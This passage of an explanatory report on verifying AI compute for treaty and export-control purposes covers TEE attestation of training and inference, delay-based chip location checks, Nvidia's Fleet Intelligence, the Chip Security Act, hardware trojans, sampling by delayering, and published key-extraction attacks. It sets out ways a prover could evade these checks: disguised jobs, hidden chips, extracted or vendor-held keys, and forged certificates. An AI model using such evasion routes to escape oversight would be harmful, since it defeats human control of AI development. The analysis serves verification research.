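gᵢ = the gradient of L(f(Wᵢ, Xᵢ)) with respect to the weights

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

Here Wᵢ is the set of weights at step i, Xᵢ is a batch of data, f is the model and L measures its error. The gradient gᵢ shows how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. The update rule u uses the gradients so far to adjust the weights.

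The verifier would run these parts separately, connect them with its own program, and check the gradient with independent code. It would also require a simple update rule, perhaps one that fits into 10,000 characters of Python. The prover could then no longer replace the weights with stored numbers during the update. The prover might still hide something in f or L, so the verifier would inspect those parts most closely, possibly with an AI model that reads code. Code written to be easy to inspect may run slowly, so the prover might also have to submit a fast version and show that both give similar results.

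Data is harder to check because it has no standard structure. A verifier could look for unusual word frequencies, trace a sample to its source, or test how well an existing model predicts it. Legitimate data in a rare language might fail these tests, and carefully disguised data might pass them. Text written by other AI models makes it even less clear what normal training data looks like.

AI data centres also run work that isn't AI, such as physics simulations, and a prover could label a forbidden training run as one of these. Baker and colleagues suggest moving such work to other kinds of chip, developing separate checks for it, or inspecting it openly when it isn't sensitive.

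They list the general problem as unsolved because nobody has a reliable way to identify the code, weights and data of a deliberately disguised job, even with full control of the system software. A verifier could store the programs securely and examine them again when better methods exist. That might deter a violation that takes years, but the later examination would come too late to stop a dangerous model that is ready in a few months.

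### The 2026 readiness ratings

Ansari's hardware taxonomy of April 2026 rated TEE attestation of AI workloads, including training, as "requires R&D" for use in governance. In September, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated TEE attestation of inference one step higher, as "near-term".

Part of the difference arises because a frontier training run covers hundreds or thousands of chips, while a single server or rack can often handle an inference request. The April rating also relied on an outdated claim that jobs on several GPUs were not supported, and on side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from a chip's timing, power use or similar signals. In September, Ansari judged that the technology for inference was ready and that AI companies' product decisions were holding back its use. None of the four services surveyed (Anthropic's, OpenAI's, Google's and Amazon's) offered attested inference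 through its ordinary programming interface. The survey left out Apple's and WhatsApp's private AI services, which Gloria Z describes as already in production, so "near-term" may be too cautious.

The two ratings also measure different things. In April, Ansari asked whether attestation was good enough for governance. The September rating covered only whether the commercial technology existed. A separate analysis of resistance to cheating found no mechanism adequate against a highly capable state running its own AI service. The better rating for inference is therefore no reason to think that attestation would work better between rival governments.

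Even the labels changed meaning, although Ansari calls the two scales identical. In April, "requires R&D" meant a plausible idea without a working prototype. In September, it meant that key components were missing and might take roughly five to ten years to develop.

Workload certificates for individual outputs received that lower rating even for inference. Each certificate would tie an output to its input, the model's weights and the TEE that produced it. None of the four companies offers them. Anthropic and Google sign parts of a model's intermediate reasoning, but mainly so that their own systems can confirm that nobody has altered it. An outside verifier could not use these signatures to tell which model produced an answer, or to find answers that a company never declared.

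## How is attestation used to check where AI chips are?

Compute accounting depends on a list of the prover's chips and their locations, and officials who enforce export controls need the same list. GPS is poorly suited to locating chips because, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out, its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through a data centre's walls. The leading alternative combines the chip's signature with a measurement of how long its reply takes to arrive.

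### Measuring distance by delay

The verifier sets up a trusted computer, called a landmark server, at a known place. The server sends the chip a fresh random number and starts timing. The chip signs the number with its attestation key, much as it would sign an attestation report, and sends it back. No message can outrun light, which covers about 200,000 km a second in optical fibre, and the message has to go there and back. The chip's distance is therefore at most

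signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a valid reply from a chip after 10 milliseconds. The chip must be within 200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km. Mainland China is about 2,000 km from Kuala Lumpur, so the chip can't be there. Someone cheating could in principle use radio links, which carry signals at nearly 300,000 km a second. If the verifier allows for that, the limit becomes 1,500 km, which still rules out mainland China.

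The margin is smaller where a border is close. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to show that a chip was not in China. *AI Compute Governance* estimates that signing the reply probably takes less than a millisecond, which could still be much of that time.

The signature ties the reply to one particular chip. Without it, a smuggler could send the chips to China and leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to reply in their place. Even with the signature, the computer could forward each message to the real chip in China, but the extra journey would add at least 20 milliseconds by fibre, so the server would no longer get a fast reply.

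All this assumes the key stays inside the chip. If someone extracted it, any computer in Malaysia could produce the chip's signatures. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware rather than by a key. Their prototype re-identified up to 100% of GPUs, but only in small tests.

### Why a slow reply proves little

A fast reply is good evidence that a chip is nearby, because even a cheat cannot make a message travel faster than light. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because network congestion or deliberate delay could also cause it. A chip that takes 40 milliseconds to answer could be 4,000 km away or across the street.

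Ordinary network trouble can therefore make an honest operator look suspicious. *AI Compute Governance* suggests timing the network separately, by sending an unsigned message to where the chip is supposed to be. If the unsigned message takes 30 milliseconds and the signed one takes 30.5, the network is probably just slow. If the signed one takes 55, something may be forwarding it. This comparison is useful with honest operators, but a dishonest one could use its control of the data centre's network to slow the unsigned messages to match.

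A chip also can't respond while it is in a crate or a warehouse. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) lists this as a limitation and suggests starting with delay checks, then using a video tour or an inspection if something looks wrong. Inspections are expensive but more reliable than videos, which an operator could stage or generate with AI. Missing responses can still be informative in a large shipment, because a few chips normally fail but it would be abnormal for 2,000 to stop responding in the same week.

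The equipment would be cheap, though estimates of its cost are hard to reconcile. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer cites another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The estimate of less than $1 million may be realistic, because a demonstration on Nvidia H100s used existing Google cloud servers as landmarks.

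### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

By December 2025 Nvidia had privately demonstrated its own way to check where chips are. TRT World reported that the system relied on the confidential-computing features of Nvidia's latest GPUs and estimated a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Customers could choose whether to install it.

Nvidia made the software, called Fleet Intelligence, generally available in May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes an open-source program that runs on the customer's servers, reads data from the GPUs and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. It works with the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations, but includes cryptographic attestation only for Blackwell and Rubin. This excludes the H100 and H200, which are Hopper chips, even though the H100 demonstration showed that signed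 location checks can work on that generation.

The software was unlikely to catch many smugglers while it was optional, because operators could decline to use it, as Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. In early November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia reportedly began requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies to use the software if they wanted to become official partners. On 30 November it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the US to use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for US Commerce Department audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that Nvidia would also check customers' sites after delivery.

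Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* notes that the company gave no total for comparison, so outsiders can't calculate what share of its exported chips the software covers. Nvidia hasn't announced when the requirement will start, and TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* found no stated penalty for ignoring it.

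Three days after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee. In his opening statement, quoted in Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026), he presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect and prevent smuggling. He had said in 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted, but he now told senators, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*). He blamed a complicated supply chain, in which Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, who build them into machines for cloud companies and data centres.

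Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that US authorities are investigating. About a month earlier, Huang had said Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of its GPUs. At the hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren said some of those chips were reportedly turning up in Shanghai. Huang replied that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was still investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He said Nvidia had put the company on a no-sale list after failing to get access for some inspections. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

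Huang's count and Warren's claim could both be true, because a count covers only the day it is made. Regular signed checks would at least show when a chip stopped responding from its approved site.

### How much smuggling is there?

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken into China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. *This Chip will Self-Destruct* (Kellerman) cites about 140,000 for 2024 alone. That would have been about 10% of China's AI training capacity, but higher estimates put the share at 40%.

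Investigators have traced far fewer. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group, examined transactions from 2022 to 2025 and, according to Tom's Hardware, identified $13.4 million worth of Nvidia GPUs moving through regional trade routes. It also linked Megaspeed to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases, though these purchases don't prove smuggling. In October 2026 Nvidia called the diversion that authorities and the media had found "a drop in the ocean" compared with the computing China already had. That comparison leaves out smuggling that went undetected.

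US prosecutors alleged in March 2026 that an intermediary had bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that about $510 million of equipment went to China within a few weeks. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports that the defendants allegedly showed inspectors replica servers. A replica might fool a human inspector, but it could not answer a signed challenge because it would not contain the genuine chips' keys.

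Chip prices are harder to establish. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a deal that sent more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. That is at most $37,500 per chip, and it may include the price of the servers that house them. At that price, 450,000 chips would be worth about $17 billion. The highest estimate for landmark servers, $12.5 million a year, is less than 0.1% of that.

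### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster sponsored a matching bill in the House. The original version would have required location checks on exported AI chips within 180 days. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The requirement applies only as far as practicable, using techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government about credible signs of diversion.

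The mechanism need not involve attestation. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists the options as periodic audits at the customer's site, periodic certifications by American companies that control the chips, location checks through a landmark server, and anything else the Commerce Department approves. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who admits to having no legal background, reads the March text as requiring only one of about four such options, with the department choosing which. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, which could give smugglers time to prepare. The alleged use of replica servers suggests this is a real weakness.

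By early December the bill was close to becoming law. The Senate had included it in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December, shortly before Huang's hearing, the Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, gave the last approval needed to put it in the final version. Congress had not yet published or voted on that version, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Eastland's sources said the chip bill had changed little in the negotiations, and her account still describes a choice between "location tracking" and "inventory monitoring".

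The sponsors have argued from the start that the technology exists. Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters in 2025 that much of it was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts agreed (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*). He later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could comply but had never put this in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed his account, which Infobae took from MIT Technology Review.

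The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". A former congressman quotes this approvingly in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) and argues that tracking would drive customers to Chinese suppliers. He compares tracking with the strict export rules that Congress put on American satellites in 1998, after which foreign manufacturers advertised satellites with no American parts.

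The objection that location checks are infeasible is hard to defend now that Nvidia has its own product, since the company would hardly require foreign customers to use software that couldn't locate a chip. The objection that the checks are untested is stronger, because a system that works for cooperative customers may still fail against a smuggler trying to deceive it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, concedes that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware would be. It argues that they would still deter large operations, since a smuggler would have to fake the location of thousands of chips.

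Cost is a weak argument against location checks in particular. In September 2026 researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, compared ways of verifying location. Infobae, again relying on MIT Technology Review, reports that they found signal-based checks cheaper than the alternatives, and describes these checks as the hardest to evade. The Congressional Budget Office's analysis of the House bill (CBO, 2026) doesn't establish what the tracking itself would cost. CBO expected the bill's reporting duties to cost companies less than $214 million a year, but it did not count chip security requirements attached to export licences as a mandate.

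### Is a location check a backdoor?

China's top cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the US access to secure systems. Nvidia replied in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). It argued that hackers could also use any secret way in. In the US, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* also warns that adding location features could weaken the systems that use the chips.

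The basic check needs no backdoor. The chip signs a random number, which reveals the chip's identity and a rough limit on its distance from the landmark server, but none of the data it is processing. The server doesn't need to be able to give the chip instructions. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the Act, says the text explicitly forbids backdoors.

Fleet Intelligence sends Nvidia's cloud service far more data than this, including how busy the GPUs are, how much power they use and how heavily they use their memory. A foreign government might reasonably object to an American company holding these records about its data centres, even though the software cannot switch off a chip. Customers can inspect the open-source program, but that doesn't tell them what the GPU's own firmware does.

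Foster's next proposal, a bill planned for 2027, may add to the suspicion. It would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before going online. Like the periodic licences that Baker and colleagues propose, this would let the issuer disable chips in another country. Beijing could then say that location checks were the first step towards a kill switch.

### Who is using the chip, and for what?

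Avellar separates three things that an export regulator may want to verify: where a chip is, who is using it and what they are using it for. Delay checks cover only the first, so they miss a forbidden user who rents chips in an approved data centre. The Commerce Department covers such rentals in a separate rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Enforcing that rule will require cloud companies to know who their customers are.

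A location check also can't show whether a chip is running a weather simulation or a forbidden training run, or even whether it is busy. A verifier would need workload certificates or other evidence for that. Location checks would mainly help verifiers count chips, which compute accounting depends on. If 500 registered chips stopped responding, the verifier would know how much computing power might have moved to a hidden site and which serial numbers to look for.

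Even that count would be harder to get between rival governments. Each side would need landmark servers it trusted near the other's data centres, and those data centres would have to accept outside connections. The count would also include only registered chips whose makers supported the check. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, according to Townhall, and Nvidia's system can't locate any of them.

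## Why would evading sound attestation require making or altering chips?

If a verifier had a complete list of the prover's chips and could trust every report they signed, the prover could no longer cheat just by loading different software. It would need different chips. This is the reasoning behind the claim that hardly anyone could afford to defeat attestation. In its strongest form, the argument has five premises:

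1. Nobody can extract the attestation key from a genuine chip.
2. Nobody can subvert the firmware that measures and records what the chip runs.
3. The vendor certifies only honest chips, meaning chips with no hidden alterations and with keys that nobody has copied.
4. Every AI chip is on a register that the verifier can check.
5. The prover must attest every job, and unexplained computing counts as a violation.

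A prover can't hide the training of a forbidden model by changing software alone. It has to use a registered chip, and that chip has to produce a record of the job. If the prover changes the training program, the measurement changes too. It can't make the firmware record a false measurement, and it can't forge a report on another computer because it has no certified key to sign it. If it runs the job without a report, the verifier will notice the missing chip-hours.

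The five premises don't rule out the prover disguising the job so that the verifier misreads an accurate record. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

If all five premises held, a custom chip wouldn't help either, so the prover has to break at least one of them. The argument assumes that someone who only has finished chips can't break the premises about keys, firmware and attested jobs. That leaves the premises about the vendor's certification and the register, which depend on how chips are made and counted.

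Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, sets out much of this reasoning. Shavit proposes that firmware on each AI chip should occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, and that attestation should show that the chip is running this firmware. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, and governments would monitor the supply chain. Shavit calls this a "chain of guarantees", which begins with the claim that anyone training a large forbidden model "must do so using chips that the Verifier is aware of". The conclusion about custom chips is an inference from this argument, and Shavit doesn't assume that the first two premises hold against a state. Shavit includes inspections partly because someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine its attestation.

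Gloria Z considers the fifth premise for a single data centre, where every chip would have to attest that it was running approved code. She doesn't think this would settle the matter, largely because the verifier would still have to trust the chip vendors.

### What would a custom chip achieve?

Making a new chip isn't enough to pass attestation. The prover could put a key in the chip and program it to sign any report, but the verifier would check the key's certificates and find that they don't lead back to a trusted vendor's root key. A state could set up its own vendor with its own root key, but the verifier would first have to agree to trust that key.

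A custom chip is therefore useful for evasion in only three situations: nobody knows it exists, so nobody requests a report from it; it is a certified product that the designer or foundry (the factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) has secretly altered; or it carries a key taken from a genuine chip.

### Chips that nobody knows about

A chip in a hidden data centre breaks the premise that every chip is on the register (4), so it doesn't have to defeat any security feature. It could come from a secret production line, but a smuggled Nvidia chip would work equally well, so hidden computing doesn't always require making a chip.

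A register would also miss many older chips. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to find them. Scher and Thiergart point out that factories could add new security features to every new chip, but that someone would have to find existing chips through owners' declarations, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Semiconductor Engineering's *New Rules Put The Squeeze On Semiconductor Gray Market* describes how chips from legitimate factories that are surplus or failed testing can also return to the market without a verified origin.

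A register of new chips looks more feasible. In 2023, according to Shavit, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with the 14-nanometre or finer technology used for efficient AI training. Inspectors could film the key machines continuously and count the wafers, the silicon discs on which a factory prints many chips. A larger number of companies then cut up the wafers and package the chips, so someone would have to record every transfer, and the last recorded holder would be responsible for anything that went missing. A directory would list each finished chip's identifier and owner, and the owner would report any sale or damage.

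The foundry may already have much of this information. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips it made*, Naci Cankaya argues that finding the hardware has to come before every other check, and suggests starting with the foundry's records.

The prover would need a hidden factory to make custom chips without appearing in anyone's records. Shavit suggests looking for one by tracking lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns. A draft treaty article published by If Anyone Builds It would monitor chip production through to testing and server assembly, as well as inputs such as the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used for the finest patterns. It would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment more tightly than sales of chips, because chips last only a few years, while a country could join the treaty, build up a chip industry and then leave. Ansari warns that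 the opportunity may not last, because chipmaking could spread to more countries before the necessary hardware is ready.

A verifier that relied on separate monitoring equipment instead of the prover's chips would have the same difficulty. The draft proposal *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes such a system. A commenter objected that it would fail if a government could build data centres the verifier did not know about. The author agreed, but left the problem outside the proposal's scope and thought the solutions would be more political than technical.

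### Altered chips with genuine certificates

A dishonest chip can pass attestation if the vendor has certified it. This violates the premise that the vendor certifies only honest chips (3), although the vendor may not know the chip is dishonest.

A chip can be altered at many points before its owner receives it. *ZTEE*, by the cryptocurrency research organisation Flashbots, describes the usual sequence. Designers write code that describes the circuit, and specialised software turns the code into a layout, a picture of the chip in many layers. The foundry prints the layout in silicon. As many as ten parties may then handle the chip during packaging and testing. A designer could add a malicious circuit to the code, or a foundry could change the layout before printing it. Engineers call such an addition a hardware trojan.

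For example, a trojan might wait for a secret number and then make the chip record the hash of an approved program, whatever it was running. The report would still carry a valid signature and certificate. A trojan could also leak the attestation key or weaken the chip's defences against side-channel attacks.

An untrusted designer could also understate how fast the chip is. If the real speed were 10% higher than the official one, a data centre with 10,000 of these chips would have the equivalent of 1,000 extra chips, which would not be counted if compute accounting used the official figure. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing new chips with known ones. A more precise method would be to scan the circuits, work out how many operations they can do per clock cycle, and measure the clock speed independently.

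The prover might not need to alter the chip if the vendor helped. Shavit raises the possibility that the two could collude to write firmware with a hidden way to switch off the logging. The vendor would sign the firmware, so the chip would accept it as genuine.

This kind of cheating is therefore easiest for a state that controls a chip designer or foundry. A state that buys its chips abroad would have to recruit or infiltrate a foreign company, and the chips it buys might themselves be altered to target it. China's questioning of Nvidia about the H20 chip in July 2025 reflected this worry, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

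### A genuine key in a different machine

A substitute chip with a genuine key could sign whatever the prover wanted. Extracting the key from a finished chip would violate the first premise. If someone at the factory kept a copy of the key, the original chip was never honest in the sense the third premise requires.

The claim about custom chips is weakest when the prover holds a certified key or can get one certified. Gloria Z points out that anyone in that position can in principle produce valid reports "without possessing the physical chip". An ordinary computer could sign false reports while genuine chips did the forbidden work. The prover would need a custom substitute only if it also had to deceive someone who inspected the hardware. Even then, a convincing exterior might pass a quick inspection, since the chip industry association SEMI reports that counterfeiters now copy packaging,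 serial numbers and simple aspects of a chip's behaviour.

How easily someone could copy a key at the factory depends on where the key comes from. In a common method called key injection, a party generates the key outside the chip and then writes it into the chip's fuses. That party can keep a copy. Keeping a copy doesn't change the chip, so examining the chip under a microscope couldn't reveal it.

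Flashbots therefore recommends that the chip generate its own key from electrical noise, in storage that only the random number generator can write to. The chip could do this after delivery, when the factory no longer has access. Flashbots would add a second key based on a physically unclonable function, a circuit whose output depends on tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can reproduce. In principle, trying to read those differences directly would destroy the key. The verifier would still have to know that a public key came from inside a genuine chip before anyone certified it.

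### Taking chips apart

A trojan is a physical object, so the verifier can look for it. Baker and colleagues suggest that the designer could first disclose the chip's design. The verifier could then monitor the factory to confirm that it prints this design, take finished chips apart to look for differences, or both.

To examine a finished chip, technicians remove its layers one at a time (delayering) and photograph each with a scanning electron microscope. They compare the images with the disclosed layout, then check that the layout matches the disclosed circuit and contains nothing extra. Chip companies already use such methods to investigate faults and patent disputes. The verifier could instead rerun the design software and compare the resulting layouts, but this can take 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for one design, and the software may produce a slightly different layout each time.

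Comparing the chips with one another won't reveal a trojan that the foundry has put in all of them, so the verifier needs a trustworthy layout to compare them with. Layouts are usually secret. Flashbots explains that even a willing designer often can't publish one, because it would reveal confidential details of the foundry's manufacturing process. When the leading chips were at about 2 nanometres, the most advanced process with openly published details was 130. A verifier of AI chips would therefore need confidential access to the layout, with permission from both the designer and the foundry. Baker and colleagues think disclosure may harm companies less than it seems to, partly because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip designs.

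Delayering also destroys the chip and is slow, since a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Technicians could save time by stripping many copies to different depths and scanning them all at once. They could also scan only the parts that matter for attestation, which should include the read-only memory that holds the first firmware to run, because that firmware measures itself and a malicious version could hide. A small, separate security module would be easier to inspect, but Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that Nvidia's GPUs lacked one and used a processor with broader duties instead.

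### How many chips should the verifier sample?

Suppose a fraction f of the chips are altered and the verifier picks n chips at random. Each chip is honest with probability 1 − f, so the chance that all n are honest is (1 − f)ⁿ. If examining an altered chip always reveals the alteration, then

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are altered, the chance that a random sample of 300 includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The total number of chips hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

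But the prover needs a certain number of altered chips, not a certain percentage. If it needs 1,000 of them for a forbidden job, then the more chips it owns, the smaller the share it has to alter. The last column of this table uses Baker and colleagues' price of $30,000 for an H100.

| Chips owned | Share altered | Samples for a 95% chance | Value of chips destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 29 | $0.9 million |
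| 100,000 | 1% | 299 | $9 million |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 2,995 | $90 million |

In every row, the verifier destroys about 0.3% of the chips. That loss may be bearable once, but new chips arrive every year, and the microscopes and specialists cost extra.

The verifier has to choose the chips after the prover has received them, and the prover must not be able to swap them. In Shavit's proposal, inspectors would check that the serial number burned into each chip matched the one they had asked for. They would also have to be suspicious if many of the chosen chips were lost or broken.

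The formula overstates the chance of detection if technicians can miss an alteration. If they recognise an altered chip with probability d, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − df)ⁿ. With 1% of chips altered and d at 20%, sampling 300 chips gives about a 45% chance of detection, and the verifier would need to sample about 1,500 to reach 95%.

The faster method of stripping chips to different depths has a similar effect when altered chips are rare. If a trojan is visible in 5 of 100 layers and technicians examine one layer of each chip, d is at most 5% and the verifier would need about 6,000 chips. This matters much less if the foundry has altered every chip, since even a small sample examined at every depth would include the trojan.

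Shavit uses a similar calculation for inspections that leave the chip intact. In one example, a prover with 100,000 H100s trains a model on 314 of them for a year, using about 10²⁵ operations. Each chip saves a snapshot of the weights every ten days on average, so about 95% of those 314 chips, or 0.3% of all the prover's chips, would save at least one within 30 days. At that rate, 771 inspections a year give a 90% chance of finding the run within 30 days of its end. For a future world with 10 million faster chips, Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could do the work. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programmes, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

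Inspectors would read the chips' logs and look for signs of tampering, which is far cheaper than delayering. But a chip with a well-designed trojan might have a normal log and no damage, so the verifier would still need to take some chips apart.

Both kinds of sampling give the prover reason to expect that cheating will be discovered, but neither prevents it. Ansari recommends a similar standard for hardware used to govern AI, which should be tamper-evident, as in nuclear inspections, but doesn't have to be tamper-proof.

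### Subtle changes and dishonest designs

Flashbots notes that trojans are harder to detect in chips with smaller features because current imaging has limited precision, although smaller features also make a finished chip harder to tamper with. Baker and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful about detection, citing research suggesting that carefully targeted delayering may reveal even trojans that exploit a circuit's electrical behaviour instead of adding ordinary digital logic.

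If the disclosed design itself contained a back door, every chip would match the design, and comparing the two would not expose the back door, however good the microscopes. The verifier would have to understand the design well enough to recognise the back door. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so a complete review is hardly realistic. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a design behaves as specified, takes a lot of work and is difficult to apply to complex designs.

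The best approach may be to keep the part that needs checking small and its design public. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for a root of trust, and Shavit reported in 2023 that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to build Caliptra into their chips. The verifier would still have to confirm that the open component controlled the chip's security, since Baker and colleagues warn that it could be a decoy.

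If existing chips proved inadequate, Scher and Thiergart estimate that more secure ones would take at least two years to develop. That includes extensive testing and enough checking to convince both sides that nobody had deliberately added a back door. Replacing most of the chips in use would then take more than a year.

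## Can attestation be defeated without making a chip?

The argument for custom chips assumes that nobody can extract the attestation key from a genuine chip or subvert the firmware that measures its software. Since 2025, researchers have published examples of both, all on processors that anyone could buy.

### The published breaks

Some attacks required physical access to the server. In 2025 a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham extracted sensitive information from protected cloud servers using limited access to the motherboard and a module that cost less than €50, according to KU Leuven. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post on an Ethereum research forum, describes another group that needed under $1,000 of equipment and less than 45 minutes to obtain a key that could forge reports from Intel's older SGX technology. TEE.fail,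 an attack announced in October 2025, used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys, including attestation keys, from Intel and AMD servers, according to SecurityWeek.

Two attacks reported in 2026 are worse for a verifier because they require only control of the server's software, which its owner always has. Tom's Hardware reported in April that researchers at ETH Zurich had read and changed the memory of confidential virtual machines on AMD servers, and could also forge attestation reports. In May, Shen and Qin (2026) described in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* how they extracted the root secret of AMD's EPYC Milan, an older server processor, which let them forge a report for any firmware version.

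Shen and Qin claim their result only for Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP. TEE.fail affects recent hardware. In its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and its Xeon 6 line as affected.

TEE.fail steals keys from the CPU, but it also undermines Nvidia's attestation because only the CPU's report covers the AI program. With the CPU's key, an attacker could run AI workloads on the GPU with no TEE protection and still pass the check. Valid reports from the CPU and GPU therefore no longer prove that the approved program gave the GPU its work. The GPU's own key may still be safe, and if so, a location check signed by the GPU would still work.

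### Outside the guarantee

Intel and AMD didn't dispute the TEE.fail results. Intel repeated its position that such physical attacks are outside the scope of its guarantees. AMD plans no fix for the same reason, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). After the earlier findings, Intel had said it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. CyberInsider reported that Nvidia had also acknowledged the problem and that all three companies were considering mitigations.

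AMD doesn't apply this rule to every physical attack. In December 2025 it released firmware updates for a different one. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the updates as extra protection against an attack outside the product's threat model (the vendor's statement of which attackers the product should withstand). Nvidia's threat model is harder for an outsider to assess. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) examines Nvidia's software directly because the official documents cover many details briefly or not at all.

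Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a cloud customer. Asad and colleagues point out that the same company usually owns the building and runs the hypervisor. AMD's design trusts that company not to attack the hardware, but trusts none of the software it runs. The company has a reputation to protect, and an attack with equipment inside the data centre would involve several employees, any of whom might reveal it. The forum post quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google before joining Apple. She says it is meant to make it "technically too expensive" for anyone to force a cloud company to hand over customers' data.

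Under a treaty, the owner of the building is the party suspected of cheating. A verifier has to assume that the prover can open any server, keep it open for as long as it likes and order its staff to help. The vendors' guarantees don't cover this situation. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) likewise concludes that users of systems that protect large sums of cryptocurrency have to trust the place where the machine is.

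An attacker may not need to extract many keys. In Gloria Z's example, a prover hid a forbidden training run on the equivalent of 100 GPUs, which would fit in 13 servers with eight GPUs each. If each server has two CPUs, there would be 26 CPU keys to collect. According to the forum post, TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes, so collecting them all might take six and a half hours, not counting preparation. Keeping the operation secret could be harder than carrying it out, since the technicians could report it to a whistleblower programme.

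### A certificate for a machine that doesn't exist

A prover that controlled the vendor's certifying key wouldn't need a genuine chip's key. It could create a new attestation key on a laptop, make up a chip identifier and sign a certificate linking the two. The laptop could then sign a report claiming that approved software was running on a server that didn't exist. The certificates and signature would be valid, and the measurement would match that of the approved software.

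The vendor always has this power, and so would anyone who stole the key or could force the vendor to use it. Asad and colleagues write that a customer who relies on SEV-SNP replaces trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* states a suspicion, acknowledged as speculation, that Intel and AMD also keep the root secrets of every CPU they sell and that the US government could secretly demand them. But according to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), AMD does hold the secret behind the kind of signing key it offers to cloud companies.

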